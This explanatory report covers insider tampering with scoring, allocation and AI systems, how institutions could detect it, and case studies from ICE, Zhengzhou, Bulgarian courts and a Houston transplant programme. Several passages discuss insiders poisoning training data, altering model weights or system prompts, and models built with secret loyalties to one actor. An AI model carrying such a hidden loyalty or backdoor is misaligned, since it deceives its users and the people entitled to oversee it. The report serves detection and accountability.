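# Insider tampering with deployed AI systems and how institutions could detect it

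## What is insider tampering, and which parts of an AI system can be changed?

Insider tampering is when someone with legitimate access to a computer system changes how it behaves without authority, or hides the change from people entitled to know about it. This report covers systems that score people, rank things, allocate scarce goods or answer questions, such as chatbots or the software a benefit office may use to choose whom to investigate. People who depend on these systems usually see only the results. A claimant who gets a letter opening an investigation cannot tell whether the office applied its approved rules or a rule that someone altered the week before.

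An insider is anyone whose job or contract gives them access to the system, from a temporary contractor to the chief executive. *Defining Insider Threats*, guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), also includes people who used to have access. But CISA defines the threat as harm to the organisation itself, which leaves out harm to people outside it. An official who quietly makes a scoring tool harsher may harm thousands of members of the public without harming anyone in their own agency.

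The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *tampering* as an "intentional but unauthorized" act that modifies a system, its components, its data or its intended behaviour. This excludes accidents and anything approved by a person with the authority to do so. Most disagreements about the word start with what counts as unauthorized.

A system has integrity if nobody has changed it secretly or without authority. NIST's *integrity* entry collects some two dozen definitions. Several count any unauthorised change as a breach, while others count only changes that are "unauthorized and undetected". *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report that urges the US government to test and set standards for defences, calls for systems free from "secret or unauthorized" modification. A secret change breaches integrity under this definition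 even if the chief executive approved it.

Theft is a separate problem from tampering. Someone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training that determine its outputs, breaches confidentiality but doesn't change how the model answers. Conversely, Banerjee argues in a shorter post that a company could guard its weights perfectly against theft and still be running a model that somebody has altered.

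Honest errors and announced policy changes are harder to distinguish from tampering, because from outside all three look like a system behaving differently. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an announced change and an error in Claude Code, the company's coding assistant. The announced change came on March 4, 2026, when Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long thinking sometimes made the interface appear frozen. A dialog inside the product explained the decision. Users disliked it, and Anthropic reversed it on April 7. The error came in a March 26 update meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code reviews and several layers of tests all missed the bug, and engineers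 who had full access and wanted to find it took over a week to confirm the cause.

OpenAI's routing of ChatGPT messages is closer to a borderline case. In September 2025 The Decoder reported that the company was testing a system that sent individual messages on sensitive or emotional topics to a stricter model, and that users could tell only by asking. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. He said the company had mentioned the routing before and that ChatGPT would name the active model on request. So the policy was public, but users could barely see when it was applied. That is hard to call tampering, but it raises the question of how much notice users are owed. OpenAI has since gone further with Codex, its coding agent. Its *Cyber Safety* page discloses that monitors send suspicious Codex traffic to a less capable model, and in a forum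 thread, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, the company said it planned to notify the users it reroutes.

### Three kinds of case

The simplest case is a change that nobody authorised, such as a clerk lowering a friend's score or an engineer rewriting a chatbot's instructions. Every definition above covers it, and the institution's leaders have good reason to look for it. Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as moderately likely attackers of AI systems. They reason that legal penalties deter insiders, but that insiders know where the monitoring gaps are. The law may deter them less than it appears to, because as far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has yet tested whether the main US computer crime statute covers an employee who subverts a model using access the employer granted.

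Sometimes a superior orders the change without the authority to do so. Suppose a statute reserves the investigation threshold to a minister, and a department head tells a programmer to lower it anyway. The programmer uses her own account and follows her boss's instruction, perhaps in good faith, and the records show a routine edit. *Categories of Insider Threats*, from the Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), a US industry association, defines the threat by acts "in contravention of law or policy", which covers the department head's order. But someone still has to compare the order with the rule about who may give it, and the subordinate who received it is best placed to do so.

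An institution's own leaders may also order a change that is within their powers and not disclose it. Whether this is tampering is disputed, and the standard definitions mostly suggest that it isn't. A director with the power to set a threshold has authorised the new one, so the act does not meet NIST's second condition. It also falls outside INSA's definition if no law forbids it and the director writes the policy. CISA's wording requires harm to the organisation, but the change may have been what the organisation wanted. Calling every unannounced change tampering would also make the word cover ordinary management. Firms constantly adjust their products without issuing notices, and an anti-fraud office that published its threshold would help cheats avoid detection.

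The answer depends on who was entitled to know. A claimant may have no right to learn the threshold, but the court that hears her appeal, the auditor, or the legislature that funded the tool based on a particular description often does. Leaders who change the system and let those bodies keep relying on the old description have deceived the people whose job is to check them. That seems a good reason to prefer the wording "secret or unauthorized", although each case will then require an argument about who should have been told what. Banerjee and Aarne concede that the distinction between "editorial standards" and "enforced loyalty" is already blurred in human organisations. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper on models that covertly serve one actor, focuses on whether a loyalty is documented, because governance, market pressure and public scrutiny can perhaps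 deal with one that the developer has written into a model's published specification, but not with one built to escape them.

Undisclosed orders from the top are also the hardest to detect from within. The approvals are genuine, and the running system matches the approved version because the leaders approved the changed one. Anyone who investigates ultimately reports to the people who gave the order. Banerjee and Aarne add that senior leaders can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. But an order usually passes through several people, and each person who carries it out is a possible witness.

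### The parts of a deployed system

The first part an insider can change is the input records, which are the facts about a person or case that the system works on. For a chatbot, these are the user's message and any documents the software fetches to go with it. An insider who edits a record can change the system's answer without changing the program.

Insiders can also tamper with a system's rules or weights. A traditional program has rules that one programmer writes and another can read. A machine-learning model instead has weights, often billions of them, and no single weight has a meaning that a reviewer could check. Insiders can alter the weights directly, swap in a different set, or corrupt the training data that produces them. Banerjee and Aarne consider corrupted data the main danger and worry less about crude edits to the weights. Much of the data for the later stages of training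 comes from private sources, so an attacker generally needs inside access to reach it. Developers can detect crude edits by comparing the model with saved earlier copies and seeing that its performance has dropped, though Banerjee's post cautions that developers in a hurry may never look at the evidence they have.

Parameters here are settings outside the program code, such as a threshold or a multiplier. Claude Code's default reasoning effort was one example. Machine-learning researchers also use the word for a model's weights.

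A chatbot also has a system prompt, the standing instructions that its operator places before the user's message. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, notes that operators often use it to define a model's tone, rules or context. The prompt is ordinary text, and small edits to it can have unforeseen effects. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that capped the length of its replies, after several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in performance on one test, and the company removed the line on April 20.

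Many services now run several models behind one name, and a router decides which one handles each request. At the launch of GPT-5, for example, OpenAI presented a family of models as one system that switched to deeper reasoning when needed (Fortune, 2025). Routing can fail even when every model is intact. In August 2025, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a fault sent 0.8% of requests for one Claude model to servers set up for a different purpose. A routine rebalancing of traffic then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

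After the model computes its output, other software processes it. This software may round a score, sort a list or block certain replies. In a language model, it also picks each next word from the probabilities the model computed. During the same weeks in 2025, a fault in this word selection sometimes dropped the most probable word, and another fault put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic's tests missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read.

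Finally, an insider can edit the logs. Some logs record what the system did, and a change log records who changed what in the system and when. Editing a log removes the evidence that another change altered someone's score, but does not alter any score itself.

### One claimant, four changes

An imaginary benefit office gives claimants 10 points for each missed appointment in the past year, 15 for each change of address and 20 for a late income report. It investigates anyone who scores above 60. One claimant has missed two appointments, moved once and filed one late report. She scores 20 + 15 + 20 = 55, so the office does not investigate her. There are at least four places in the system where an insider can reverse that result.

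| Change | Her score | Threshold | Result | Where the change would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 60 | No investigation | |
| Her record: two missed appointments become three | 65 | 60 | Investigation | Claimant database, set against the appointment calendar |
| Point value: a late report costs 30 instead of 20 | 65 | 60 | Investigation | Rules file, set against the approved list of points |
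| Threshold: 60 becomes 50 | 55 | 50 | Investigation | Settings file, set against the approved threshold |
| Final output: "no" becomes "yes" | 55 | 60 | Investigation | Results file, where score and decision disagree |

An auditor who recomputes her result from the current files will catch only the altered output, because 55 is not above 60. In the other cases the arithmetic is consistent, so the auditor needs to compare the files with something from outside the running system, either the appointment calendar or a copy of the rules the office approved.

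The four changes also differ in how many other people they affect. If 400 of the office's 10,000 claimants score 55 or 60, the lower threshold sends all 400 to the investigators, who will probably notice the extra work. The false appointment affects one person and will not show up in any statistic. If the insider lowers the threshold on Monday and restores it on Friday, the settings file will look correct the following week, and only a history of the file would show what happened.

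### Hashes, signatures and version control

A hash is a short digest of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash. If someone changes 60 to 50 in the settings file, the new hash looks nothing like the old one, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same hash. The office can therefore record the hash of each approved file and recompute it later to check for changes. An insider who can replace both the file and the recorded hash can defeat this check, so somebody else should hold the reference copy. A hash also covers only one file. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the problems never affected the model weights, so a hash of the weights would have matched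 throughout.

A digital signature ties a file to whoever approved it. The signer has two mathematically linked keys, one private and one public. Software combines the private key with the file's hash to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key approved exactly these contents, and makes it hard for that person to deny it. It does not show that the signer had the right to approve them or told anyone who ought to know, so if the director orders the threshold lowered to 50 and signs the new file, the signature is still valid.

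Version control software keeps every saved version of a set of files, each with its author's name, a time and usually a short explanation. Programmers most often use a program called Git, and can see line by line how one version differs from the next. Version control would expose the threshold that dropped on Monday and rose on Friday, provided the insider made the edits through it. In Git each version's hash depends on the version before, so anyone who rewrites an old entry changes every later hash, and colleagues with their own copies can spot the mismatch. But Git takes the author's name from the user's own settings, so the name proves little without a digital signature. Git also doesn't record changes that an administrator makes to a threshold directly in a live database.

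ETSI's standard calls for all of this in some form, but only some of it is required. The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Developers *shall* release hashes for model components that they make available to others. They *should* keep an audit log of changes to system prompts and other configuration, and they *can* show it to operators and users. The system prompt therefore has weaker protection, even though anyone with access can change it by typing a sentence. Operators *shall* also tell end-users before they update a model, but the standard's end-users are people who use the system, which excludes the claimant whom the benefit office scores.

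### Why simple software still matters

Many documented cases involve software far simpler than a chatbot. The risk tool that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses in detention decisions is more like the benefit office's list of points than a language model, and many other cases involve a short program or a single setting. Exceptions include Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

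These cases still bear on AI because a language model in use has the same sort of machinery around it as the benefit office's program. The Claude incidents of 2025 and 2026 show that this machinery can change a model's behaviour for weeks while its weights stay the same. The same questions also arise about who may approve a change, who keeps the log, and whether a subordinate can refuse. But nobody can yet inspect a file of weights the way an auditor can open the benefit office's rules file and find 30 where the approved list has 20.

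## How have officials changed systems that score people?

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests immigrants it wants to deport, then decides within 48 hours whether to detain each of them while their case proceeds. Since early 2013, its officers have run nearly every adult they take into custody through the Risk Classification Assessment, a program that recommends detention or release. The program scores people on hundreds of factors, using points that officials set by hand. ICE did not publish the points, so Evans and Koulish pieced them together in *Manipulating Risk* (2020) from more than 1,700 pages of internal rules, training material and memos. They had to sue for the documents because the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, first said it had none on how the tool measured risk.

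The officer starts by noting any special vulnerability, such as pregnancy or a serious illness, and the program checks whether a statute requires detention. It then computes two scores. Public safety points come mainly from criminal records, and in the first version a drunk-driving arrest was worth 7 points with or without a conviction. Flight risk points come mainly from an interview, and ties to the community lower the total. Originally, a spouse or child with US citizenship took off 2 points, and a lawyer, a work permit, living with close family and six months at one address took off 1 each. Someone with all of these scored −6, which counted as a low flight risk, but without the lawyer and the work permit the same person scored −4, which was medium.

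The tool combined the two risk levels into one of four recommendations: release, detain but allow release on bond (a sum the person forfeits by failing to appear), detain without bond, or leave the decision to a supervisor. In the first version, it recommended release only for people rated low on both risks. The officer then agreed or disagreed, and a supervisor made the final decision, with written reasons for any departure from the tool's recommendation.

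Many detainees can ask an immigration judge to review that decision, but they have to request the hearing themselves, often without a lawyer, and may wait weeks for it. Evans and Koulish add that ICE withholds the tool's output from the judge, the lawyer and the detainee.

### Bond disappears in 2015

ICE edited the tool often. Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, found 19 versions in records of 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016. Some edits moved people into a higher risk category although nothing about those people had changed. Under the first version, one recent conviction for possessing a drug other than marijuana scored 2, and a total of up to 4 counted as a low risk to public safety. In January 2014, ICE raised the score for that conviction to 4 and lowered the low-risk maximum to 3. That conviction alone now made a person a medium risk, which ruled out a release recommendation.

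The same update also made the tool more lenient toward people with a low public safety risk and a medium flight risk, whom it began recommending for release. Citing an internal email, Evans and Koulish report that this change was meant to reduce how often supervisors overrode the tool. They object that the tool was supposed to bring supervisors' decisions into line with risk, not to be adjusted to match them. ICE could answer that supervisors weigh things the program ignores, such as threats to national security or the lack of ties to a home country, so a designer might reasonably learn from their overrides. But Evans and Koulish asked for the evidence behind the choice of risk factors and the later changes, and received none.

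ICE made a bigger change in February 2015, after President Obama had announced new enforcement priorities. It gave 14 flight risk points to anyone who had entered without authorisation after January 1, 2014, and 9 points were enough for a high-risk rating. It dropped most of the older factors, including a history of absconding. It also stopped the system from recommending bond for anyone.

Field office directors received an email about the new scoring on February 11. The tool made its last bond recommendation in New York two days later, according to *Declaration of David Hausman* (Hausman, 2020), an analysis of ICE records that a former American Civil Liberties Union attorney prepared for a lawsuit against the agency. The tool had recommended bond in 21% of New York cases until then, and it did so in none of the 11,185 cases afterwards. Officers also set bond for fewer people, from 559 in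 2014 to 45 in 2015 and one in 2016.

The share of New York cases that ended in detention without bond rose from 60% in 2014 to 92% in 2015, a far larger rise than the 2017 one that later made the news. The new priorities also changed whom ICE arrested, and the number of cases halved, so the edit cannot explain the whole rise. Koulish and Evans (2020) point out in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* that the public knew nothing about it.

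### Release disappears in 2017

On June 5, 2017, under President Trump, ICE removed "release" from the tool's options as well, so it could only recommend detention or refer a case to a supervisor. ICE also cut the rate of referrals by two-thirds. After that, more than nine in ten recommendations were to detain.

Much else in immigration enforcement changed that year, so comparing 2016 with 2018 would not isolate the effect of the software. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman 2025, *Journal of Law and Economics*) instead compares decisions just before the software change with decisions just after it, a method called regression discontinuity in time. The method attributes a jump at that date to the change, assuming that nothing else relevant shifted abruptly on the same day. Gradual trends do not produce such a jump. Hausman found that releases, including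 releases on bond, fell from about 10% of decisions to about 5%.

ICE officers did little to make up for the missing release recommendation. They overrode "detain" only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to overrule an officer who ordered a release against the tool's advice. Even before the edit, officers rejected well over half of the tool's release recommendations but almost none of its detention recommendations. By contrast, in one study that Hausman cites, judges setting bail in criminal cases overrode more than half of the detention recommendations they received. He suggests that ICE officers, who answer to their supervisors, may lack the independence to do the same.

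Hausman could not separate the effect of removing the release recommendation from that of changing the flight risk scores, so the estimate covers both. If managers also gave officers a new instruction that day, the estimate of the software's effect would include the effect of that instruction too.

Hausman's earlier New York figures suggest that the software doesn't explain everything. They show what the tool recommended each year for people it rated low on both flight risk and danger, and how many of those people ICE detained without bond.

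| Year | People rated low on both | Tool: release | Tool: supervisor decides | Tool: detain | Detained without bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 331 | 234 | 1 | 96 | 35% |
| 2015 | 124 | 79 | 1 | 44 | 76% |
| 2016 | 113 | 82 | 0 | 31 | 58% |
| 2017 | 244 | 148 | 72 | 24 | 85% |
| 2018 | 163 | 0 | 144 | 19 | 97% |

All 148 release recommendations in 2017 came before the edit took effect. Yet ICE released only 33 of these low-risk people that year and set bond for three more, so at least 112 people stayed in detention even though the tool had recommended their release. Koulish and Evans found the same pattern in the override rate for people with a low public safety risk, which rose from about 15% in February 2017 to almost 40% in May.

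The figures suggest that officers in New York had begun detaining low-risk people months before the edit, and that ICE then changed the tool to match, although Hausman's declaration said the edit "precipitated" the change in their decisions. The edit still made a difference to supervisors, who no longer had to override a release recommendation and explain why when they wanted to detain a low-risk person.

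As the last row of the table shows, the modified system mostly gave no answer for low-risk people in New York and passed the case to a supervisor, who nearly always chose detention. Defense One (2018) gave the common but inaccurate description that the system always answered "detain".

### How the change came out

Reuters reported the removal in June 2018, a year after it happened. Homeland Security confirmed it in a statement published by Defense One and said the change was meant to align ICE's processes with an executive order on border security. That order called for an end to "catch and release", according to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. The statement did not name the official who ordered the edit.

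ICE's main defence, given by a spokesman quoted in the complaint in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*, was that staff could override the tool. Its recommendations had never been binding, but officers almost never overrode them in favour of release, so this power did little to offset the edit. Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* also quoted an assurance that the tool could still make recommendations on bond. By then it had not recommended bond to anyone in New York for more than three years.

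In July 2018 the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) asked ICE for records about the changes and their outcomes under the Freedom of Information Act. It heard almost nothing for months and sued in December. It eventually obtained the spreadsheets that Hausman analysed. In February 2020 the NYCLU and the Bronx Defenders, a public defence organisation, used them in a class action, Velesaca v. Decker, which accused ICE's New York office of a "No-Release Policy".

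The complaint's main statistic was that ICE released 47% of low-risk people before June 2017 and 3% afterwards. The Bronx Defenders (2022) later gave the second figure as 4%. Based on Hausman's counts, the figures differ because the 47% includes people for whom ICE set a bond and the 3% appears to leave them out, so 4% is the fairer comparison.

ICE answered that no such policy existed and that its officers used their discretion in each case. Judge Alvin Hellerstein, relying on the detention statistics, found that the plaintiffs could likely prove otherwise, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*. On March 31, 2020, he barred the New York office from applying stricter release practices than it had used before June 6, 2017.

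The parties settled in March 2022. For about three years, ICE's New York office had to consider release in every covered case, take into account disabilities and what the person could afford to pay, record its reasons on a worksheet and send the plaintiffs' lawyers quarterly reports. It did not have to reach any particular outcome. Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022) reports that ICE still denied ever having had a no-release policy. The terms Documented lists cover what officers must consider and record, but not what the tool recommends.

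Detention hardly changed after the settlement. From then until February 2025, the New York office released 0.8% of people and set bond for another 0.4%, Newsday reported. The quarterly reports supplied the evidence for Hellerstein's 2025 ruling that the office was violating the settlement and had not changed its practices "in any measurable way". He ordered ICE to work out a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers and, the Bronx Defenders said, extended the monitoring by a day for every day that ICE failed to comply.

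### Can an agency tamper with its own tool?

There is a fairly good case that the edit was ordinary policy. ICE owned the tool, a president had publicly ordered tougher detention, and Homeland Security confirmed the edit when journalists asked. If the people who ordered the edit had the authority to do so, it falls outside NIST's definition of tampering.

The officials may not have had the authority to make this change, though. Federal law requires an individual custody decision for each of the people at issue in Velesaca. ICE's lawyers acknowledged in the case that a no-release policy would be inconsistent with immigration law and regulations, at least without a formal rule-making open to public comment. If the edit put such a policy into effect, whoever ordered it had no authority to do so that way. But ICE never admitted to the policy, the judge ruled only on what the plaintiffs were likely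 to prove, and the suit concerned one office's practice rather than the national software.

The change is easier to fault for its secrecy. Detainees had a right to an assessment of their own case, but the agency used a risk assessment tool that could no longer recommend release, however low the risk. Neither the detainees nor the judges who reviewed their detention could see that. Hausman calls the episode a "nontransparent administrative policy change", which seems the safest label. It would also count as a breach of integrity under the wording "secret or unauthorized" if detainees and judges were entitled to know about it, as they seem to have been. The same applies to the removal of bond under Obama.

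### Red codes in Zhengzhou

Officials' actions in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province in central China, in June 2022 are much less open to dispute. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Chinese local governments gave people green, yellow or red health codes on their phones. People with green codes could travel and enter public places. Those with red codes were treated as infection risks, barred from most public places and often quarantined. The colour was supposed to depend on factors such as test results, travel and contact with infected people. People also scanned a venue code when they entered stations, shops and offices, which created a record of where they had been.

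That April, several rural banks in Henan stopped letting customers withdraw their savings. Depositors from around the country travelled to Zhengzhou in June to demand their money, and many found that their health codes had turned red. Some depositors who had not gone to the city also got red codes. The people affected all had accounts at the banks but no shared exposure to the virus. They complained online and to journalists, and the provincial health authority said it was looking into the complaints.

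On June 22 the city's disciplinary commission reported that two officials had decided without authority to give the depositors red codes. They were Feng Xianbin, who headed the department that handled "social control" for the city's pandemic response, and Zhang Linlin, a deputy there who also led the local Communist Youth League. Three other people carried out the order, including a manager at a local data company. Together they turned 1,317 depositors' codes red. Of these depositors, 446 had come to Zhengzhou and scanned a venue code there. The other 871 were elsewhere and had scanned a Zhengzhou code that somebody sent them.

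The commission removed Feng from his posts and demoted Zhang. The three who had carried out the order received demerits. So acting on a superior's instruction earned them lighter penalties but did not excuse them. The commission was itself part of the city's party apparatus, so its finding that the decision went no higher than Feng and Zhang warrants some caution.

Some depositors later reported that their codes had turned red again. If they were right, someone with access to the system could still turn codes red, and the penalties had not deterred them.

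### A changed rule and changed records

ICE changed a rule for everyone its officers assessed nationwide, while the officials in Zhengzhou left the rules alone and changed the records of people they had chosen. An auditor who compared ICE's rules from May 2017 with those from July would have found the missing recommendation in minutes. An auditor in Zhengzhou would have found nothing by comparing rules, and would have had to pick out individual red codes and ask for the test result or contact that justified each one.

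The total number of red codes would not have helped much in Zhengzhou either. The 446 depositors who came to the city were a tiny fraction of its more than 12 million people, and an ordinary outbreak could have produced as many red codes. In New York, by contrast, before the edit the tool had recommended release for 69% of people rated low on both risks, and afterward it recommended release for none of the next 322. Anyone with the data would have noticed that drop, but only ICE had the data for more than a year after the edit.

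The Zhengzhou officials were caught within about ten days, while ICE's edit stayed out of the news for a year. The most likely reason is that depositors could see the colour of their own codes and knew whether they had been near an infection, but detainees in New York saw only the decision to hold them. Even a detainee who learned what the tool recommended for him would have needed hundreds of other people's results to work out that it no longer recommended release for anyone.

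Changing records also takes more work. Matching bank customers to entries in the health code system involved more people and left more traces than switching off one recommendation. The officials could instead have written a rule that turned the code red for any customer of the listed banks, much as ICE's 2015 version gave 14 points to everyone who had entered without authorisation after a certain date. But any colleague could have read that rule in the health code software, and it would have been very hard to explain as a measure against infection.

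## How have insiders interfered with systems that assign court cases and donor organs?

Many courts assign cases to judges by lot so that nobody can choose the judge. A court president who could choose could send an awkward case to a compliant colleague, or sell the choice to one of the parties. A lottery prevents this only if nobody interferes with it, and interference is hard to notice. Unlike the depositors in Zhengzhou, who knew they had done nothing to earn a red code, a litigant who draws a hostile judge can't tell from the result whether someone tampered with the draw, because any judge on the list could have come up.

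Bulgaria's *Judiciary System Act* requires courts to assign cases at random within each division. The Supreme Judicial Council, which governs judges and prosecutors, has an instruction on the software, *Инструкция за организацията и реда за използване на програмните продукти*, that requires courts to make the draw electronically, in the order cases arrive, and document the result. The program uses no machine learning and needs only a list of eligible judges and a way to pick one at random.

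An insider who controls the draw that assigns a case could reject an unwelcome judge and draw again, or first shorten the list by marking other judges as busy. Neither method requires rigging the random number generator, which a security official at a US lottery association once did. With ten eligible judges, an insider who wants a particular one has a 10% chance on the first draw and a better than even chance within seven draws. The last draw looks honest unless the court also records the earlier ones.

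### The draws at Sofia City Court

In spring 2013 the council began checking how major courts ran their draws, with non-governmental organisations taking part. BILI, a Bulgarian legal watchdog, described resistance to the checks. Georgi Kolev, then president of the Supreme Administrative Court, questioned how the council had picked the organisations and whether the committee in charge had the authority to run the check. He was told that the council itself had ordered it, but the council gave later checks to a different committee.

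BILI's *Unauthorized Intervention in the Random Case Assignment Software is Possible* summarises inspections at three courts. The software at the Supreme Administrative Court and Sofia City Court was so poorly secured that someone could manipulate it "with no traces of any irregular intervention". BILI considered the Supreme Court of Cassation's program adequate. It also found that the parties to a case had no way to protect their interest in a random draw, and that the council's inspectorate did not supervise the draws properly. BILI had made only a few visits and lacked some relevant information, so its findings show only that rigging was possible. Because tampering could leave no trace, clean records from the two weaker courts would have been poor evidence of honest draws.

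In November 2014 the insolvency of Corporate Commercial Bank, a large lender that had failed that year, came before Sofia City Court. Bulgaria's judicial council never received the protocol, or official record, of the initial selection of a judge. The court blamed its internet connection, but the council found nothing to support that explanation, according to *Check Finds Failure in Court Case Random Distribution System*, a report by the Bulgarian news agency BTA. Kalin Kalpakchiev, a council member, said there were serious suspicions of manipulation but the real reason for the missing protocol was not yet clear. If somebody had rejected the first judge drawn and drawn again, the missing protocol would have shown it, but the check did not establish that anyone had done so.

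Within weeks, the French ambassador went on television to question how the same court had assigned a bankruptcy case against subsidiaries of Belvedere, a French drinks group. Fifteen of the court's judges then demanded in a letter the dismissal of its president, Vladimira Yaneva, and her deputies, Bogdana Zhelyavska and Petya Kruncheva (BTA, *Fifteen Judges from Sofia City Court Demand Leaders' Resignation*). The leadership replied that circulating such letters hurt the 550 people who worked at the court and damaged its public image (BTA, *Sofia City Court Leadership Issues Position on Judges' Letter*).

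On December 12, the Bulgarian Judges Association asked the council to replace the allocation program, Law Choice, immediately and find a temporary solution while independent specialists designed a new program transparently. BTA's *Judges Association Wants Case Allocation Software Replaced Immediately* also reports that the justice minister, Hristo Ivanov, was considering having the government build a program and donate it to the courts, and that he doubted the existing procurement order would produce a reliable one. A better program would have fixed the weak security that BILI described, but it would have done less about a court leader who decides which judges count as available.

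### One juror in 24 of 27 cases

The strongest evidence of interference at the court concerns its lay jurors, members of the public who sit beside the judge in some criminal trials. A juror's vote counts as much as the judge's, as Burgas District Court explains, so two jurors can outvote one judge. Bivol, a Bulgarian investigative news site, found that one juror had sat in 24 of 27 cases heard by Kruncheva, who headed the criminal division. Bivol put the odds of this happening by chance at one in 1.2 × 10⁵⁴.

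The binomial formula produces that figure. If an event has probability p on each of n independent tries, the chance that it happens exactly k times is

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n tries. Here n is 27 and k is 24, and there are 2,925 ways to choose which 24 cases include the juror. Bivol's figure fits a pool of 250 eligible jurors with one drawn per case, which makes p equal to 1/250. The result is 2,925 × (1/250)²⁴ × (249/250)³, or about 8.1 × 10⁻⁵⁵. On the same assumptions, the average juror would sit in about a tenth of one case out of the 27.

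Those assumptions may not hold. Some Bulgarian panels have two jurors, including the one for a 2025 case reported in BTA's *Judge Svetla Daskalova to Take On Case Against Varna Mayor*, and a second draw doubles p. Far fewer than 250 jurors may also be able to come to court on a given day. The odds change as follows.

| Jurors available | Drawn per case | Chance that a given juror sits in exactly 24 of 27 |
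|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 | 1 in 1.2 × 10⁵⁴ |
| 250 | 2 | 1 in 7.4 × 10⁴⁶ |
| 10 | 2 | 1 in 40 trillion |
| 4 | 2 | 1 in 46,000 |

Even with only four people available, the result would be very surprising. It also hardly matters if Bivol went looking for the most suspicious pairing of judge and juror, because searching 250 jurors across 100 judges would multiply the chance of finding such a run by at most 25,000, from one in 10⁵⁴ to about one in 10⁴⁹.

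The result depends most on the formula's assumption that every case is a separate draw. If the court drew jurors once for a whole series of hearings, or if most of the 27 cases were linked and shared a panel, all 24 appearances could come from one or two draws and would not be odd. A clerk might also have kept calling the same dependable juror whenever others failed to turn up. That would explain the appearances without any corrupt motive, though the selection would still not be random.

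The calculation is very good evidence against a separate, fair draw in each case, but it doesn't give the odds that the court's leaders are innocent or show who picked the juror or why.

The Supreme Judicial Council later examined the division. By Bivol's account, the council's report confirmed that jurors there were not allocated randomly and listed several other breaches. This supports Bivol's main claim, though Bivol doesn't say that the council endorsed the odds. The council noted the report but took no further action, and the justice minister did not ask for disciplinary proceedings against Kruncheva.

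BTA's *Justice Ministry Finds Disparate Practice in Random Case Allocation* reports that in December 2021 the ministry found that courts and prosecution offices still followed different procedures for allocating cases, some of which went beyond the rules. The prosecution service ignored two requests for its internal rules. Ivan Demerdjiev, the minister at the time, warned that an appeal court could annul a judgment if the panel had been formed in breach of random allocation.

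That gives a losing party a reason to challenge a draw, but the party still needs evidence that something went wrong. EUR-Lex's *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Sofiyski gradski sad* (2024) records that Sofia City Court itself asked the EU's Court of Justice how to resolve doubts about whether an assignment already made was random. By the end of 2025, at least some draws ran through a shared program, the Unified Information System of the Courts. BTA's *Sofia City Court Judge Anton Urumov Selected as Ad Hoc Prosecutor* (2025) reports that the program picked a judge to investigate the chief prosecutor. A shared system probably makes it harder for one court's staff to tamper alone, but every court that uses it depends on whoever runs it.

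### How a patient on the list can become unreachable

The US system for donor livers ranks patients instead of choosing among them at random. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), a federal contractor, maintains the database. For each patient, the transplant hospital enters donor acceptance criteria, such as the range of donor ages and weights it would accept. When a liver becomes available, the software first removes every patient whose criteria the donor does not meet, then ranks the rest, largely by how urgently they need a transplant. Patients removed in the first step are not offered that liver, however ill they are.

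The criteria have a proper medical use, since a small child can't take a large man's liver. But they also allow a hospital to block a patient from getting a liver without removing him from the list. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 480 livers a year come from donors aged 80 or under, and 15 of those come from donors aged 8 or under. Lowering a patient's maximum donor age from 80 to 8 would reduce the livers available to him from 480 to 15. Also raising the minimum donor weight to 150 pounds would probably leave none, because hardly any child of eight weighs that much. The patient would still be listed as "active". Sanjay Kulkarni, vice chair of the national transplant system's ethics committee, described patients in this position as "functionally inactive", according to Law & Crime's *'Toying with them'*.

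On March 22, 2024, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which manages organ donation in the United States, told Memorial Hermann-Texas Medical Center in Houston about "inappropriate changes" to the criteria of its liver patients. Within days the hospital suspended its liver transplants and removed the surgeon it held responsible, John Stevenson Bynon Jr., from his leadership role. The hospital said the changes affected only liver patients, but it also suspended kidney and pancreas transplants because the programmes shared leadership.

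*Memorial Hermann doctor admitted to altering transplant list, records show* (Miller, 2024) describes the 30-page report that federal inspectors wrote after visiting in April. In November 2022 one patient could receive a liver from a donor of any age up to 80, and Bynon lowered the maximum to eight. In February 2018 another patient's donor could weigh between 15 and 200 pounds, and the minimum rose to 150 later that year, so the practice had probably gone on for more than five years before the network's alert. Another entry described a patient who could accept a liver only from a 300-pound toddler, according to a 2024 New York Times report cited by Law & Crime.

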